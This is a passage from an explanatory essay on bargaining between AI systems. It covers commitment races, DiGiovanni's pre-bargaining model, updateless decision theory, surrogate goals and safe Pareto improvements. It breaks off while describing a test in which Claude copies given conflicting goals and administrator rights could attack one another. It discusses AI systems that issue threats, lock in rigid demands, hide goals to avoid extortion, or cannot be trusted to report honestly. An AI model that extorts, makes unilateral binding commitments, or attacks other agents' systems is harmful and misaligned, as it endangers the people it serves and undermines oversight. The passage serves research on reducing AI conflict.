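Suppose each driver must decide whether to commit to daring before seeing what the other has done. By the earlier calculation, daring has the higher expected payoff only if the other driver swerves with a probability above 5/6. A driver who puts that probability at 0.9 expects 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 9 = 3.6 from daring and 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 from swerving, so that driver commits. If both put it at 0.9, both commit and get −9, even though each made the best choice given its mistaken belief about the other.

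A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AI systems dispute a resource. Each can bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of it, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. If both bind their successors during that delay, the successors demand 120 per cent between them and cannot back down.

Adding payoffs shows why they might take the risk. Suppose that if both systems commit, they fight, and a fight is worth 0.2 to each on average. If only one commits, it gets 0.6 and the other gets 0.4. If both wait, each gets 0.5. If the other commits with probability *r*, committing is worth 0.6(1 − *r*) + 0.2*r* and waiting is worth 0.5(1 − *r*) + 0.4*r*, so committing is better when *r* is below one third. Two systems that each put *r* at one fifth expect 0.52 from committing and 0.48 from waiting, so both commit and get an average of 0.2 each.

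### Why thinking longer can be a disadvantage

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents may rush to make such commitments before thinking them through. The argument concerns "consequentialists" in a narrow sense, agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how the situation arose. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to a credible threat, because once the threat exists, giving in has better consequences. Kokotajlo therefore calls these agents both bullies and cowards. Concern for their reputation usually restrains them, since giving in to one bully invites others. When the stakes are high enough, or reputation matters little, whichever agent commits first can largely dictate what the others do.

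Which agent commits first depends on what each knew when it chose, not on clock time. If A commits on Monday and B commits on Tuesday without having heard about it, A gains nothing by committing earlier. An agent can also learn about a rival's commitments just by thinking carefully about the rival. In the example above, suppose A knows that B will work out A's demand and then choose whatever is best for B. A can then commit to demanding 79 per cent, because B prefers the remaining 21 per cent to a fight worth 20. B loses most of the resource because it worked out A's demand before choosing.

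B might therefore choose not to learn what A demands. If A knows this, it cannot influence B by committing, so it has less reason to demand so much. The drawback is that B may then make a demand that clashes with A's.

Agents also have good reasons to think before they commit. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or to pass and let the pot grow. Both gain if the game goes on, but each does best by stopping just before the other would. Similarly, agents would collectively benefit from learning more before they commit, but each has a reason to commit a little earlier than the rest.

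Even purely defensive commitments can cause a disaster. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war and can no longer talk through the normative disagreement described earlier.

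One objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo replies that people find it hard to bind themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have been dangerous if she could have committed to it. An AI could make such a commitment by altering its own code. Some AIs may also be hard to retaliate against, and people do fight more where no authority restrains them.

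Kokotajlo says he holds these claims weakly and does not expect disaster by default. The argument depends on how closely AI systems resemble his narrow consequentialists. A system that refuses unfair demands even when refusing leaves it worse off is harder to bully, though it can still end up in a war like the one between the two defensive AIs.

### DiGiovanni's bargaining model, step by step

DiGiovanni's bargaining model, published in June 2026, separates the decisions that Kokotajlo's argument treats as one. Two agents, Alice and Bob, dispute a resource. Each will eventually bargain using a *program*, a procedure that uses information about the other's program and the situation to determine what to demand and what to do if bargaining fails. *T* is the first moment at which both agents know which single program the other has committed to.

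Before *T*, during the pre-bargaining phase, each agent can at any time take one of three actions:

1. *Commit.* The agent rules out some of the programs it could use, or settles on a single one. It makes the restriction verifiable and tries to tell the other agent, which may take time. The restriction can be indirect, such as leaving all remaining decisions to a successor.
2. *Open or close an information channel.* Through the channel, which could be a server both agents trust, an agent learns whether the other has made a commitment.
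3. *Prepare.* The agent thinks more about its strategy, or develops better ways to commit or to control what it learns.

After *T*, the programs bargain. DiGiovanni gives an example of a program Alice might choose. It demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept whatever she demanded. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if the two disagree. Alice gets the whole resource if Bob's program accepts anything, and half if it insists on half. If Bob's program insists on 70 per cent, the two fight. Both agents can foresee the fight at *T*, but by then they have already made the decisions that cause it.

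In these terms, the two systems that each demand 60 per cent commit before learning of each other's commitment. In Kokotajlo's race, each system chooses between committing now and preparing for longer.

An agent in this model can also have a reason to close an information channel. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet commit to it credibly. In the meantime, Bob could commit to a high demand that her program would reject, but he has a reason to do so only if he expects to influence her. Alice can try to show him that he can't by closing her channel until she is able to commit. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky because Bob may be doing the same.

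*T* depends on when the agents choose their programs and verify each other's, not on a set deadline, so agents that keep preparing also postpone the bargaining. The model covers only two agents at a time, which leaves out reputation, and it also omits the choices of the developers who train them. Both omissions matter when applying the model, since a developer could make an agent less inclined to race and a watching third party could make it more cautious.

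### Why the model does not assume an equilibrium

Players who choose separately need correct expectations about each other to reach a program equilibrium. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, a follow-up to the model, DiGiovanni argues that bargaining agents may have reasons to avoid forming such expectations. An agent that learns enough about its opponent to make an equilibrium likely may find that the equilibrium is bad for it. Agents can also choose sensibly without reaching an equilibrium, like the two drivers who each put the chance of the other swerving at 0.9.

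Capable agents could perhaps form accurate expectations without looking at each other's programs, for example by studying past behaviour. A 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer supports this under some conditions, for players who face each other repeatedly. But Bob's earlier decisions may have involved much lower stakes, and he made them when he had different beliefs about other agents. DiGiovanni thinks it is unclear how Alice should extrapolate from those decisions to a single dispute unlike any before.

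Alice could also try to predict Bob by asking what she would do in his place. This works if all rational agents reason alike, but DiGiovanni thinks it more realistic that they fall into several clusters, and that introspection predicts only agents in one's own cluster. Human behavior offers little support either, because people often depart from equilibrium even in games far simpler than a choice among conditional commitments.

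Economists commonly model uncertainty about an opponent with *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, in which players do not know each other's private information but are assumed to correctly anticipate how it determines each other's actions. Alice, however, does not know which program Bob will choose, even if she knows everything about his strength and goals.

DiGiovanni therefore treats the other agent's choice like any other uncertain fact. To predict what Alice will do, one asks what she might believe about Bob and which action looks best given those beliefs. This is more realistic than assuming an equilibrium, but it yields fewer definite predictions. The model can show how two capable agents might end up fighting, but not how often they will, because nobody knows what future AI systems will believe about each other.

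### Making commitments conditional

The obvious remedy is for an agent to lower its demand if it clashes with the other's. Bob could look at Alice's program on a trusted server before choosing his own or, without seeing hers, commit to a program that starts with a high demand and lowers it if the two demands are incompatible.

Both methods reduce the risk of a fight, but Alice may be able to exploit them. If Bob looks first, he probably intends to adapt to what he finds, so Alice has a reason to write a program that demands more from anyone who has looked. If the program can't tell whether he has looked, she can watch the server herself and lock in a high demand after he visits. She has a similar reason to demand more from any program that lowers its demands to avoid a clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the same problem in its own example, where each system could agree to revoke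 its 60 per cent demand if the other has made an incompatible one, but may fear that the other would exploit this by demanding more.

Suppose again that a fight is worth 0.2 to each, and that Bob expects Alice's program to demand 75 per cent if he looks. Looking then gets him 0.25 for certain. If he instead commits blindly to an even split, he gets 0.5 if her program accepts and 0.2 if it does not. Committing blindly is better on average if he thinks the chance that her program will accept is above one sixth.

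Conditional commitments work much better in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a program called FairBot cooperates only with programs that will cooperate in return, so it cannot be exploited. As DiGiovanni explains in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), players in the Prisoner's Dilemma agree on which outcome to aim for and only need a way to reach it. When players disagree about the outcome, a program that concedes to avoid conflict can reward its opponent for demanding more.

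Alice's clause is risky for her too, because punishing Bob for looking encourages him to commit blindly, which makes a fight more likely. If she expects this, she may do better to leave the clause out. DiGiovanni claims only that conditional commitments cannot guarantee compatible demands, which is all the argument supports.

### Refusing to reward exploitation

An agent could instead commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose Bob considers an equal split fair, Alice demands 60 per cent, and a fight would leave her with 0.2. If Bob accepts with probability 0.7 and otherwise fights, she gets 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48 on average. A fair demand would have given her 0.5, so she has no reason to ask for more.

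The policy protects Bob only if Alice takes it into account when she chooses. DiGiovanni asks why Bob should be confident that she will, when he is deliberately not adapting to her policy. If she has already committed to 60 per cent, hoping that most agents will give in, the two fight 30 per cent of the time. They may also disagree about what is fair.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on decision theory and AI, has proposed a procedure for that case. Each agent starts from the deal it considers fair and offers a series of fallbacks, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other agent too. If the fair deal is worth 100 to each, the next might be worth 98 to the agent making the offer and 99 to the other. Agents with similar enough ideas of fairness should reach a deal between their starting points, and neither gains by exaggerating what it considers fair.

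But both AIs have to agree to use the procedure. DiGiovanni imagines a misaligned AI that expects an aligned one to back down. The misaligned AI may refuse to take part, because the aligned AI might demand more once it knew that the procedure would prevent the worst conflict. The aligned AI could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if the misaligned AI had refused, which may be harder to verify than other kinds of commitment.

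An agent that follows updateless decision theory acts on the policy it would have chosen before learning what it now knows, rather than choosing the best action given that knowledge. In a game of chicken, it can therefore refuse to swerve even when the other driver has thrown away the steering wheel. It will do so if refusing would have looked like the best policy in advance, even with no reputation at stake, because the policy discourages others from committing.

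Suppose a fraction *z* of drivers will dare whatever happens, while the rest dare only if they predict that the agent will swerve. An agent that always swerves gets 1 against everyone. An agent that swerves only for drivers who have not committed to daring gets 3 against those who can predict it and −9 against the others, or 3 − 12*z* on average. The second policy is better if *z* is below one sixth, so the agent has to estimate *z* before it meets the other drivers in order to choose between them.

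Updateless agents decide in advance which information should affect their actions, so they can learn other information without acting on it and do not have to avoid it. But when two such agents meet, and neither lets the other's demand influence its own, they again play a game of Chicken in which both choose at once. Each has a reason not to swerve if it initially expected the other to swerve, and they may have started with different expectations.

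An "open-minded" version of updatelessness can still prevent some mistakes. The agent does what a wiser version of its past self would have wanted, so it can correct a commitment made in ignorance. This could prevent the war between Kokotajlo's two defensive AIs if they fought only because neither had considered the other's bargaining rule. DiGiovanni notes that the agent must be able to follow such a policy and convince others that it does. Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, and that agents have a strong incentive to do so early. He once resolved to be updateless and is now glad that he could not bind himself to it.

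### Committing to only part of a strategy

In DiGiovanni's model, an agent can protect itself early without settling on a single program. It could rule out a few programs now and choose among the rest after learning more, or leave the choice to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory.

How well this works depends on what the agent fixes first. If Alice commits never to accept less than 40 per cent and Bob never to accept less than 45 per cent, they can still agree on any split that gives Alice between 40 and 55 per cent. If each sets a minimum of 55 per cent, these partial commitments make a fight certain. A low minimum avoids that danger but lets the other agent see how far it can push. Once Bob knows that Alice will accept 40 per cent, he has a reason to commit to demanding 60. She may then have to close her information channel until she has finished deciding, which brings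 back the risk of incompatible demands.

Agents that keep their options open can also miss a deal that depends on neither knowing who will come out ahead, such as the even split in Forethought's example of the United States and China. An early joint agreement avoids the danger of a commitment race, in which early unilateral demands can clash, because the parties settle on compatible terms before binding themselves.

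### Will capable agents avoid the danger?

If people can foresee the dangers of commitment races, highly capable AI systems should too. DiGiovanni partly agrees and thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. Extreme demands are riskier than fair ones because fewer kinds of agents will accept them. But two agents can still end up in a fight that leaves both worse off because each took a gamble that looked good beforehand, especially if one of them does not mind risk or has little to lose.

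Greater capability may not remove the problem, because an agent's opponents may become more capable too. An agent that reasons better can find more ways to cooperate, but also more ways to gain an advantage. Agents could coordinate if they reasoned so similarly that each could treat its own choice as determining the others' choices. Following the same decision theory is not enough to make them this similar, because they may still model the dispute differently or notice different evidence. Experience may not teach them the same way to bargain either, because what has worked for each agent depends on which opponents it has met.

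AI systems may also have to make these decisions before they are very capable. If Kokotajlo is right, the pressure to commit is strongest early, when agents understand least. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports, based on experience rather than a formal test, that current models mostly reason poorly about the conflict-reducing agreements described in the next section, even when given a lot of explanation. Human developers could make the same mistakes on their systems' behalf.

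The 2025 forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argued that agents are under no real time pressure, since each can avoid examining the other until it has finished thinking and committed to a moderate demand. Its author later reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any opponent that had made a rigid demand without knowing about the exception. This seems to have no downside, because the exception cannot have encouraged an opponent that did not know about it. But if agents add such exceptions, rigid demands succeed again.

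The author still thought that another part of the proposal could limit the damage. If two agents made overlapping demands, each would destroy only what the other took beyond its allowed share, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share fell short. If both demand 51 per cent, each ends up with 47 per cent, so a small misjudgement loses them only 6 per cent of the resource between them. But the losses grow quickly with the overlap. If both demand 60 per cent, each ends up with 20 per cent, the same as from the fight in the earlier example.

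## Safe Pareto improvements: making conflict cheaper without settling who gets what

Two agents that each demand 60 per cent of a resource can agree in advance to settle a clash in a less destructive way, even if they never agree on which of them should back down. Such an agreement is a *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI), a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off however they would otherwise have bargained. It is "safe" because it does not depend on predicting how the dispute would have ended. The agents also do not have to agree on what is fair.

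### Surrogate goals

A *surrogate goal* is a goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten it instead of what the agent's principal cares about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed an early version of the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann (2017) named it in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob may threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She therefore makes herself care strongly about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across from existing. If this works, Bob threatens to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes a harmless metal sphere instead of killing her.

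People can hardly give themselves such a goal, but developers might build one into an AI system. Suppose a system manages Alice's money, and Bob demands a sum worth 10 to each of them. If he carries out his threat, Alice loses 50 and Bob loses 1. If the system gives in 70 per cent of the time, Alice loses 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 22 on average, and Bob gains 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1 = 6.7. Suppose instead that the system is built to treat the sphere as being as bad as the harm to Alice, so it gives in to either threat 70 per cent of the time. If Bob threatens to make the sphere, Alice loses only the money, an average of 7. If Bob would lose 0.9 by making the sphere, he gains 6.73 on average, so he has a slight reason to prefer the harmless threat.

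The example works only if the system concedes as often as before. If it ignored threats about the sphere, Bob would go back to threatening Alice. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this property *concession equivalence*, and notes that a system can commit to responding this way without broadly changing its preferences.

Bob also has to believe that the system cares about the sphere. Once the system cares, it has a reason to hide this, because anyone who knows can use it for extortion. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the surrogate goal before adopting it, or building it in from the start. If Bob doesn't believe the announcement, he threatens Alice as he would have without the surrogate goal, so she is no worse off.

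It is harder to keep threats exactly as attractive as they were. The new goal could invite more extortion, because death threats are illegal and threats to make platinum spheres are not. If the goal instead made extortion less profitable, Bob might punish Alice for adopting it by targeting what she originally cared about. The relative appeal of the two kinds of threat can also change with the price of platinum, and Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds that the two sides may not know how attractive each kind is. If Alice's relatives also want her to live but have adopted different surrogate goals, Bob may still prefer to threaten her life, because that puts pressure on the whole family at once.

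Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently proposed a similar idea, objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would not want to keep it. The agent now truly dislikes the sphere, so it has the same reason to protect that goal with another surrogate, or to delete the goal to remove the threat. Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its new goals, though he admits it is unclear how to build this in.

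### Honouring the result of a simulated war

In Clifton's example, parties use a trusted war simulator to decide who gets a territory they cannot divide. Agents can also bargain exactly as they would without the simulator and use it only if they fail to agree, accepting the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Suppose two systems each demand 60 per cent of a resource worth 1, and a real fight would leave each with 0.2 on average. If a simulated war gives them even odds and the winner takes everything, each gets 0.5 on average, and neither has had to lower its demand.

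The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions two historical precedents, single combat between champions and "counting coup", in which Native American warriors of the Great Plains won honour by touching an enemy without killing him. It notes that both differ from the AI case in important ways. Powell's objection applies to these precedents too, because the loser could still start the real war.

### The formal version

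Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, gave the idea a mathematical form. They imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert in which geologists have found oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission that it considers a better strategist than itself. A commission can demand the desert or refrain, and in either case it can raise an army or not. An armed country that faces an unarmed one can invade and gets 5, while its victim gets −5. Both commissions therefore always raise an army, which leaves this game:

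| With armies | Demand | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither country had an army, the payoffs would be the same except that clashing demands would give each country 1 instead of −3, because there would be no war.

The parliaments cannot predict what their commissions will do, but they can change the commissions' instructions. Each tells its commission to raise no army and to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3. The commissions then face the same table as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, each country actually gets 1. Each parliament makes its instruction conditional on the other's, since otherwise one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

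The argument rests on two assumptions about the commissions:

- They never choose a strictly dominated action, and removing such an action from a game does not change how they play the rest.
- They play games with the same strategic structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure, or are *isomorphic*, if one can match up their actions so that each player's payoffs in one game equal *m* times its payoffs in the other plus *b*, with *m* above zero.

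Like scale invariance in Nash's bargaining solution, the second assumption reflects the fact that a utility scale is arbitrary.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the assumptions are compatible by describing players who look up their moves in a book. Each page covers one strategic structure and lists an action. A player removes the dominated actions, finds the page that matches the remaining game and plays the action listed there. Such players satisfy both assumptions, whatever actions the book lists.

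Given these assumptions, a new game is an SPI if, after the players remove all dominated actions from both games, it has the same structure as the old one and each of its outcomes is at least as good for everyone as the matching outcome in the old game. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that programs that read each other can carry out any SPI in equilibrium if the original way of playing gives each player at least its minimax payoff.

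Sometimes one player can create an SPI alone. In another of their examples, two robots choose between two projects and share a resource that robot 2 manages. Robot 1 always does better by stealing from the resource, so robot 2 guards it, which slows both robots down. Robot 1's owner can bar it from stealing and tell it to value the projects as it would if it were stealing. Robot 2 then has no reason to guard the resource. The robots choose between the projects as before, but in each possible outcome the payoff is now higher by 1 for robot 2's owner and by 1 or 2 for robot 1's owner.

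Safe Pareto improvements can be hard to find. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game.

### A token game for Chicken

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a method that does not require changing a representative's values. The players first play a *token game*, in which each writes an action, the token, on a piece of paper and both reveal their papers at the same time. The tokens have meaning only because the players have committed in advance to what they will really do after each pair of tokens.

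Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example is Chicken with an extra action, Concede, for player 2. If player 2 concedes, player 1 gets 8 and player 2 gets 0, whatever player 1 does. Swerving always gives player 2 more than 0, so conceding is dominated and player 2 would never choose it. But the total of 8 is higher than in any outcome of ordinary Chicken, and the players can share it if they can pay each other.

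| Tokens | Payoffs in Chicken | Payoffs in the token game | What the players then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both write Dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance that both dare and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve |
| **Only player 1 writes Dare** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 |
| **Only player 2 writes Dare** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 5 |
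| **Both write Swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 4 |

Each payoff *v* in the original game has become 0.5*v* + 2.5, so the token game has the same structure as Chicken, including the same equilibria. In the equilibrium where both players choose at random, each still dares with probability one sixth, but the average payoff rises from about 2.67 to 3.83. A player who would have won gets 5 either way, and its opponent gets 3 instead of 1.

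The players accept a lottery in which they might crash, because replacing it with a safe deal would change how they play. Suppose the deal were worth 4 to each. A player who wrote Dare would then get 5 instead of 4 against an opponent who writes Swerve, and 4 instead of 3 against one who writes Dare. Both players would write Dare and get 4, so a player who expected to win 5 in the original game would refuse to sign. The lottery keeps daring risky enough that both players should choose as they would have in Chicken, so both can accept the agreement even if each expects to win.

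### Commitments that others can check afterwards

In the desert example, each country has to know in advance what the other has told its commission to value. If the decision-maker is a person or a large neural network, there may be no way to check this. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) therefore studies commitments that others can verify only afterward, and uses token games as one way to build SPIs from them.

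In the token version of Chicken, the players can check afterwards which tokens they wrote, whether player 2 conceded and whether the money arrived. They don't need to know why anyone wrote Dare. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* describes this kind of verifiability as nearly necessary for any outside enforcement, since a court can punish someone for failing to pay but has trouble judging how they decided.

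Token games therefore avoid much of the difficulty of inspecting another agent's code. They still need enforcement, because player 2 will regret having to concede once the tokens have been played. The players could deposit the payments beforehand, but perhaps not a concession such as withdrawing from territory.

### Burning money, paying each other and selling bets

An SPI has to improve some outcomes without changing the structure of the game, and this can require players to throw value away. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example in which one outcome is worth 4 to player 1 and 0 to player 2, and any SPI has to raise player 1's payoff there while leaving player 2's at 0. Their SPI raises player 1's payoff to 5 by replacing that outcome with one worth 5 to each player and having player 2 commit to burning its 5. Player 2 can accept this because it gets the same as before in every outcome.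 In two-player games that have no SPI without burning, burning can help only one of the players.

Payments are more useful because they let players divide a total however they like. Suppose player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 for winning in ordinary Chicken, where nobody can concede. That outcome then has the largest total, 7. An SPI can turn each of player 1's payoffs *v* into 0.8*v* + 1.2 and leave player 2's unchanged. Player 1 then gets −6 instead of −9 from a crash, 2 instead of 1 from swerving alone, and 3.6 instead of 3 when both swerve. This works even though neither player has a dominated action to remove.

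If both players get 5 for winning, payments alone cannot help. In every outcome except the crash, the payoffs add up to 6, which is the maximum, so one player can gain only if the other loses. The agreement must therefore leave payoffs of 1, 3 and 5 as they are. The only formula *mv* + *b* that does so has *m* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the crash payoff must also stay at −9.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by having the drivers sell a bet to an outsider. The drivers agree to both swerve whatever they wrote on their tokens, so they never crash and always get a total of 6. They then pay each other so that each ends up with its original payoff for those tokens. If both wrote Dare, their original payoffs add up to −18, which leaves 24 that they must pay to whoever holds the bet. A buyer who thinks each driver will write Dare with probability one sixth expects to collect 24 × 1/36, or two thirds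 of a unit. If the buyer pays that much for the bet, each driver gets an extra third of a unit whatever the tokens are.

The buyer profits if both drivers write Dare, so the buyer must have no way to influence them. The drivers must not commit to their tokens before the sale, since they could raise the price by promising to dare, and they must not learn the price until they have played. Each must also be able to pay up to 12 units. Under these conditions, such a bet can improve almost any game in which the players' total payoff varies between outcomes, though the buyer is taking an ordinary gamble and may lose.

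### How often an improvement exists

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested the other methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. They drew every payoff independently from between 0 and 1. The table gives percentages of all the games.

| Method | An SPI exists | Only one player can gain | Both can gain and prefer the same SPI | Both can gain but prefer different SPIs |
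|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing what representatives value | 6.4 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| Agreeing on a single outcome or lottery | 7.5 | 0 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| Token games | 9.0 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Token games with money burning | 10.6 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Token games with payments | 46.3 | 33.0 | 4.9 | 8.4 |

Payments make SPIs about five times as common, but most of the added ones benefit only one player. Both players can gain in about 13 per cent of games with payments, compared with 8 per cent without. A player who gains nothing from an SPI has no strong reason to agree to it. Payments also give the players more to argue about, since each would prefer the SPI that gives it more of the money.

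Real disputes do not have random payoffs. War is usually bad for both sides, which leaves more room for improvement than in a game where one player's worst outcome is often good for the other. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how the methods compare than about how often two AI systems could use one.

### Do agents play matching games alike?

An SPI guarantees an improvement only if the agents would make matching choices in the two games. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people often coordinate on whatever stands out, such as a familiar place or a round number. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that labels and context can influence play. They count the relevant context as part of the game, so the assumption of matching choices does not cover two games whose relevant contexts differ. The theorem still holds, but anyone who wants to use an SPI has to show that the new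 context does not change how the agents play. For instance, writing Dare on paper might feel less frightening than driving at another car, even if the payoffs take the fear of a crash into account. Oesterheld and Conitzer also note that the payoffs of Chicken may depend on the danger itself, since the winner earns admiration for taking a grave risk.

The assumption about dominated actions can also fail when agents can read each other's programs. Programs such as FairBot can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though cooperation is a dominated action. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume that the representatives cannot make further commitments of their own or play the game repeatedly. AI systems that can arrange an SPI may well be able to do both.

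The alternative is to predict how the agents would have played, which may be even harder. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* describes equilibrium selection as an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem. Judging whether two games are similar enough requires much less than predicting how either will end.

Oesterheld has identified another gap in the argument. An SPI is better than the default way of playing, but an agent might prefer a third option to both. In Chicken, for example, a driver who could throw away the steering wheel first might prefer that to signing any agreement. A full justification would have to compare the SPI with everything else the agents could do, including every other commitment they could make.

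### When would an agent agree to one?

Even if an SPI would make everyone better off, each agent has to want to take part. The main worry is that agents will demand more when conflict does less damage, as people with insurance may take more risks. In the earlier dispute over a resource, a fight was worth 0.2 to each system, and committing to demand 60 per cent was better than waiting only if the chance that the other would commit was below one third. Suppose a simulated war worth 0.5 to each replaces the fight. If the other system waits, committing now brings 0.6 and waiting brings 0.5. If the other commits, committing brings 0.5 and waiting brings 0.4, so committing is better in both cases.

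If both systems would otherwise have waited and split the resource, a system that still waits now gets 0.4 instead of 0.5, so it would have done better to refuse the simulation. The higher demand does more damage if the other side never joined the agreement, because the clash then leads to a real fight.

The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore considers two conditions that an agent might require of the other before it joins:

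- *Participation independence.* An agent demands the same as it would if the other had not joined the SPI.
- *Foreknowledge independence.* An agent demands the same as it would if it had known, before setting its demands, that the other would not join.

Suppose an agent demands 60 per cent from everyone because it expects most of them to accept a simulated war, but would have demanded only 50 per cent from someone it knew would refuse. The agent satisfies participation independence, since its demand doesn't change when the other side refuses, but it violates foreknowledge independence, because it raised its demand in expectation of a less destructive conflict.

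Participation independence gives the other agent a simple reason to join, since refusing would not have brought a lower demand. Foreknowledge independence also protects agents that never join. The Center has not settled whether foreknowledge independence is necessary, and the answer affects how developers should use surrogate goals. An agent that makes its demands before adopting the surrogate goal knows that any threats will target something it does not yet care about, so it has little reason to avoid provoking them. If it already has the surrogate goal when it decides what to demand, it does have a reason to avoid threats against that goal.

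*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies when each agent would choose to take part in a safe Pareto improvement for its own benefit. The agents use *renegotiation*. Each keeps its original program but adds a step for when bargaining fails. If the other agent's program also renegotiates, each proposes a less harmful outcome, and they accept it if their proposals match. The Center gives an example in which A and B negotiate over the values of a successor. A demands half the influence. B demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation, A and B still make these demands, but if they clash, they compete for control without the doomsday device.

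DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that, under certain assumptions, each agent prefers a form of renegotiation that leaves neither worse off than if it had conceded everything to the other. This prevents the most destructive conflicts. If a fight is worth −0.3 to each agent and handing over the whole resource is worth 0, renegotiation ensures that each gets at least 0. But if a fight is worth 0.2 to each, as in the earlier dispute, the guarantee doesn't help because both already get more than 0.

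The guarantee is limited in this way because a more generous fallback could reward aggression. If an agent's fallback gives the other no more than surrendering completely would have, the other gains little by provoking a clash. The limit also helps when agents disagree about which SPI to adopt. One agent might insist on a simulated war and the other on a lottery tilted in its own favour, and they would then face the bargaining problem again. But if each offers a set of fallbacks within the limit, the sets can overlap even when the agents' favourites differ.

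The proof assumes that an agent does not expect the other to bargain harder against it because it has offered a fallback. This is reasonable if the offer lapses when the other agent bargains harder, since that agent would then lose the benefit. But the published version of the program makes part of its offer unconditionally, a flaw the Center credits Lukas Finnveden with noticing. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this, though nobody has confirmed it formally. Agents might also judge each other by crude signs, for example by treating any agent that uses SPIs as an easy target.

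The agents must also choose their programs independently and be able to verify what the other's program would have demanded in other circumstances. The Center reports unpublished work suggesting that the result may hold even if the agents don't choose independently. Verifying what a neural network would have done remains much harder, as described earlier. The Center hopes a surrogate goal could make this easier, because others might only need to check that the agent has the goal.

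### Early choices that could rule these agreements out

Developers could prevent SPIs by accident. Suppose a company forbids its AI system to change its values without human approval, which seems a sensible protection against misalignment. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal to limit further damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach any humans, and thinks this would add little risk. But the exception relies on the system being honest about whether the new goal is a surrogate and whether it can reach any humans, and the original rule was meant to avoid relying on the system's honesty.

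A system could also rule out SPIs itself by making a rigid commitment before considering the alternatives. The Center plans to test whether current models recommend such commitments, including when a user asks for one, and whether they suggest an SPI when it would clearly help. It will also test whether models can recognise an SPI, reason correctly about why another agent might accept it, and tell settled questions from disputed ones. It will start with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents.

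So far the Center's only evidence is one preliminary example and the informal impression, mentioned earlier, that models reason poorly about SPIs. It expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases and is unsure how well findings about today's models will apply to future ones. It also warns that training models to avoid early commitments could delay the commitments that an SPI needs.

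The Center thinks that systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe will probably work all this out for themselves, since every party gains from an SPI. It still argues for acting now because a system can be very capable in other ways without reasoning well about an unfamiliar kind of bargain, and an early mistake may be impossible to reverse.

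## How current AI agents settle conflicting goals, and who bears the cost

Current AI agents sometimes reach a settlement without being given a mechanism for it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave agents conflicting goals and watched how the conflict ended.

In each run, three copies of the same Claude model worked on separate virtual machines (computers simulated in software). A fourth machine ran a *backend*, the part of an online service that users don't see. The researchers told one copy to rewrite this backend in the programming language Rust, another in Go, and the third in TypeScript. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. The researchers did 120 four-hour runs per model.

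Several of Fearon's causes of war were present from the start. The agents could not easily divide the prize, because each wanted its own version to be the one in use. Each knew its own instructions but not the others'. They also had administrator rights, so whichever attacked first could stop the others from responding.

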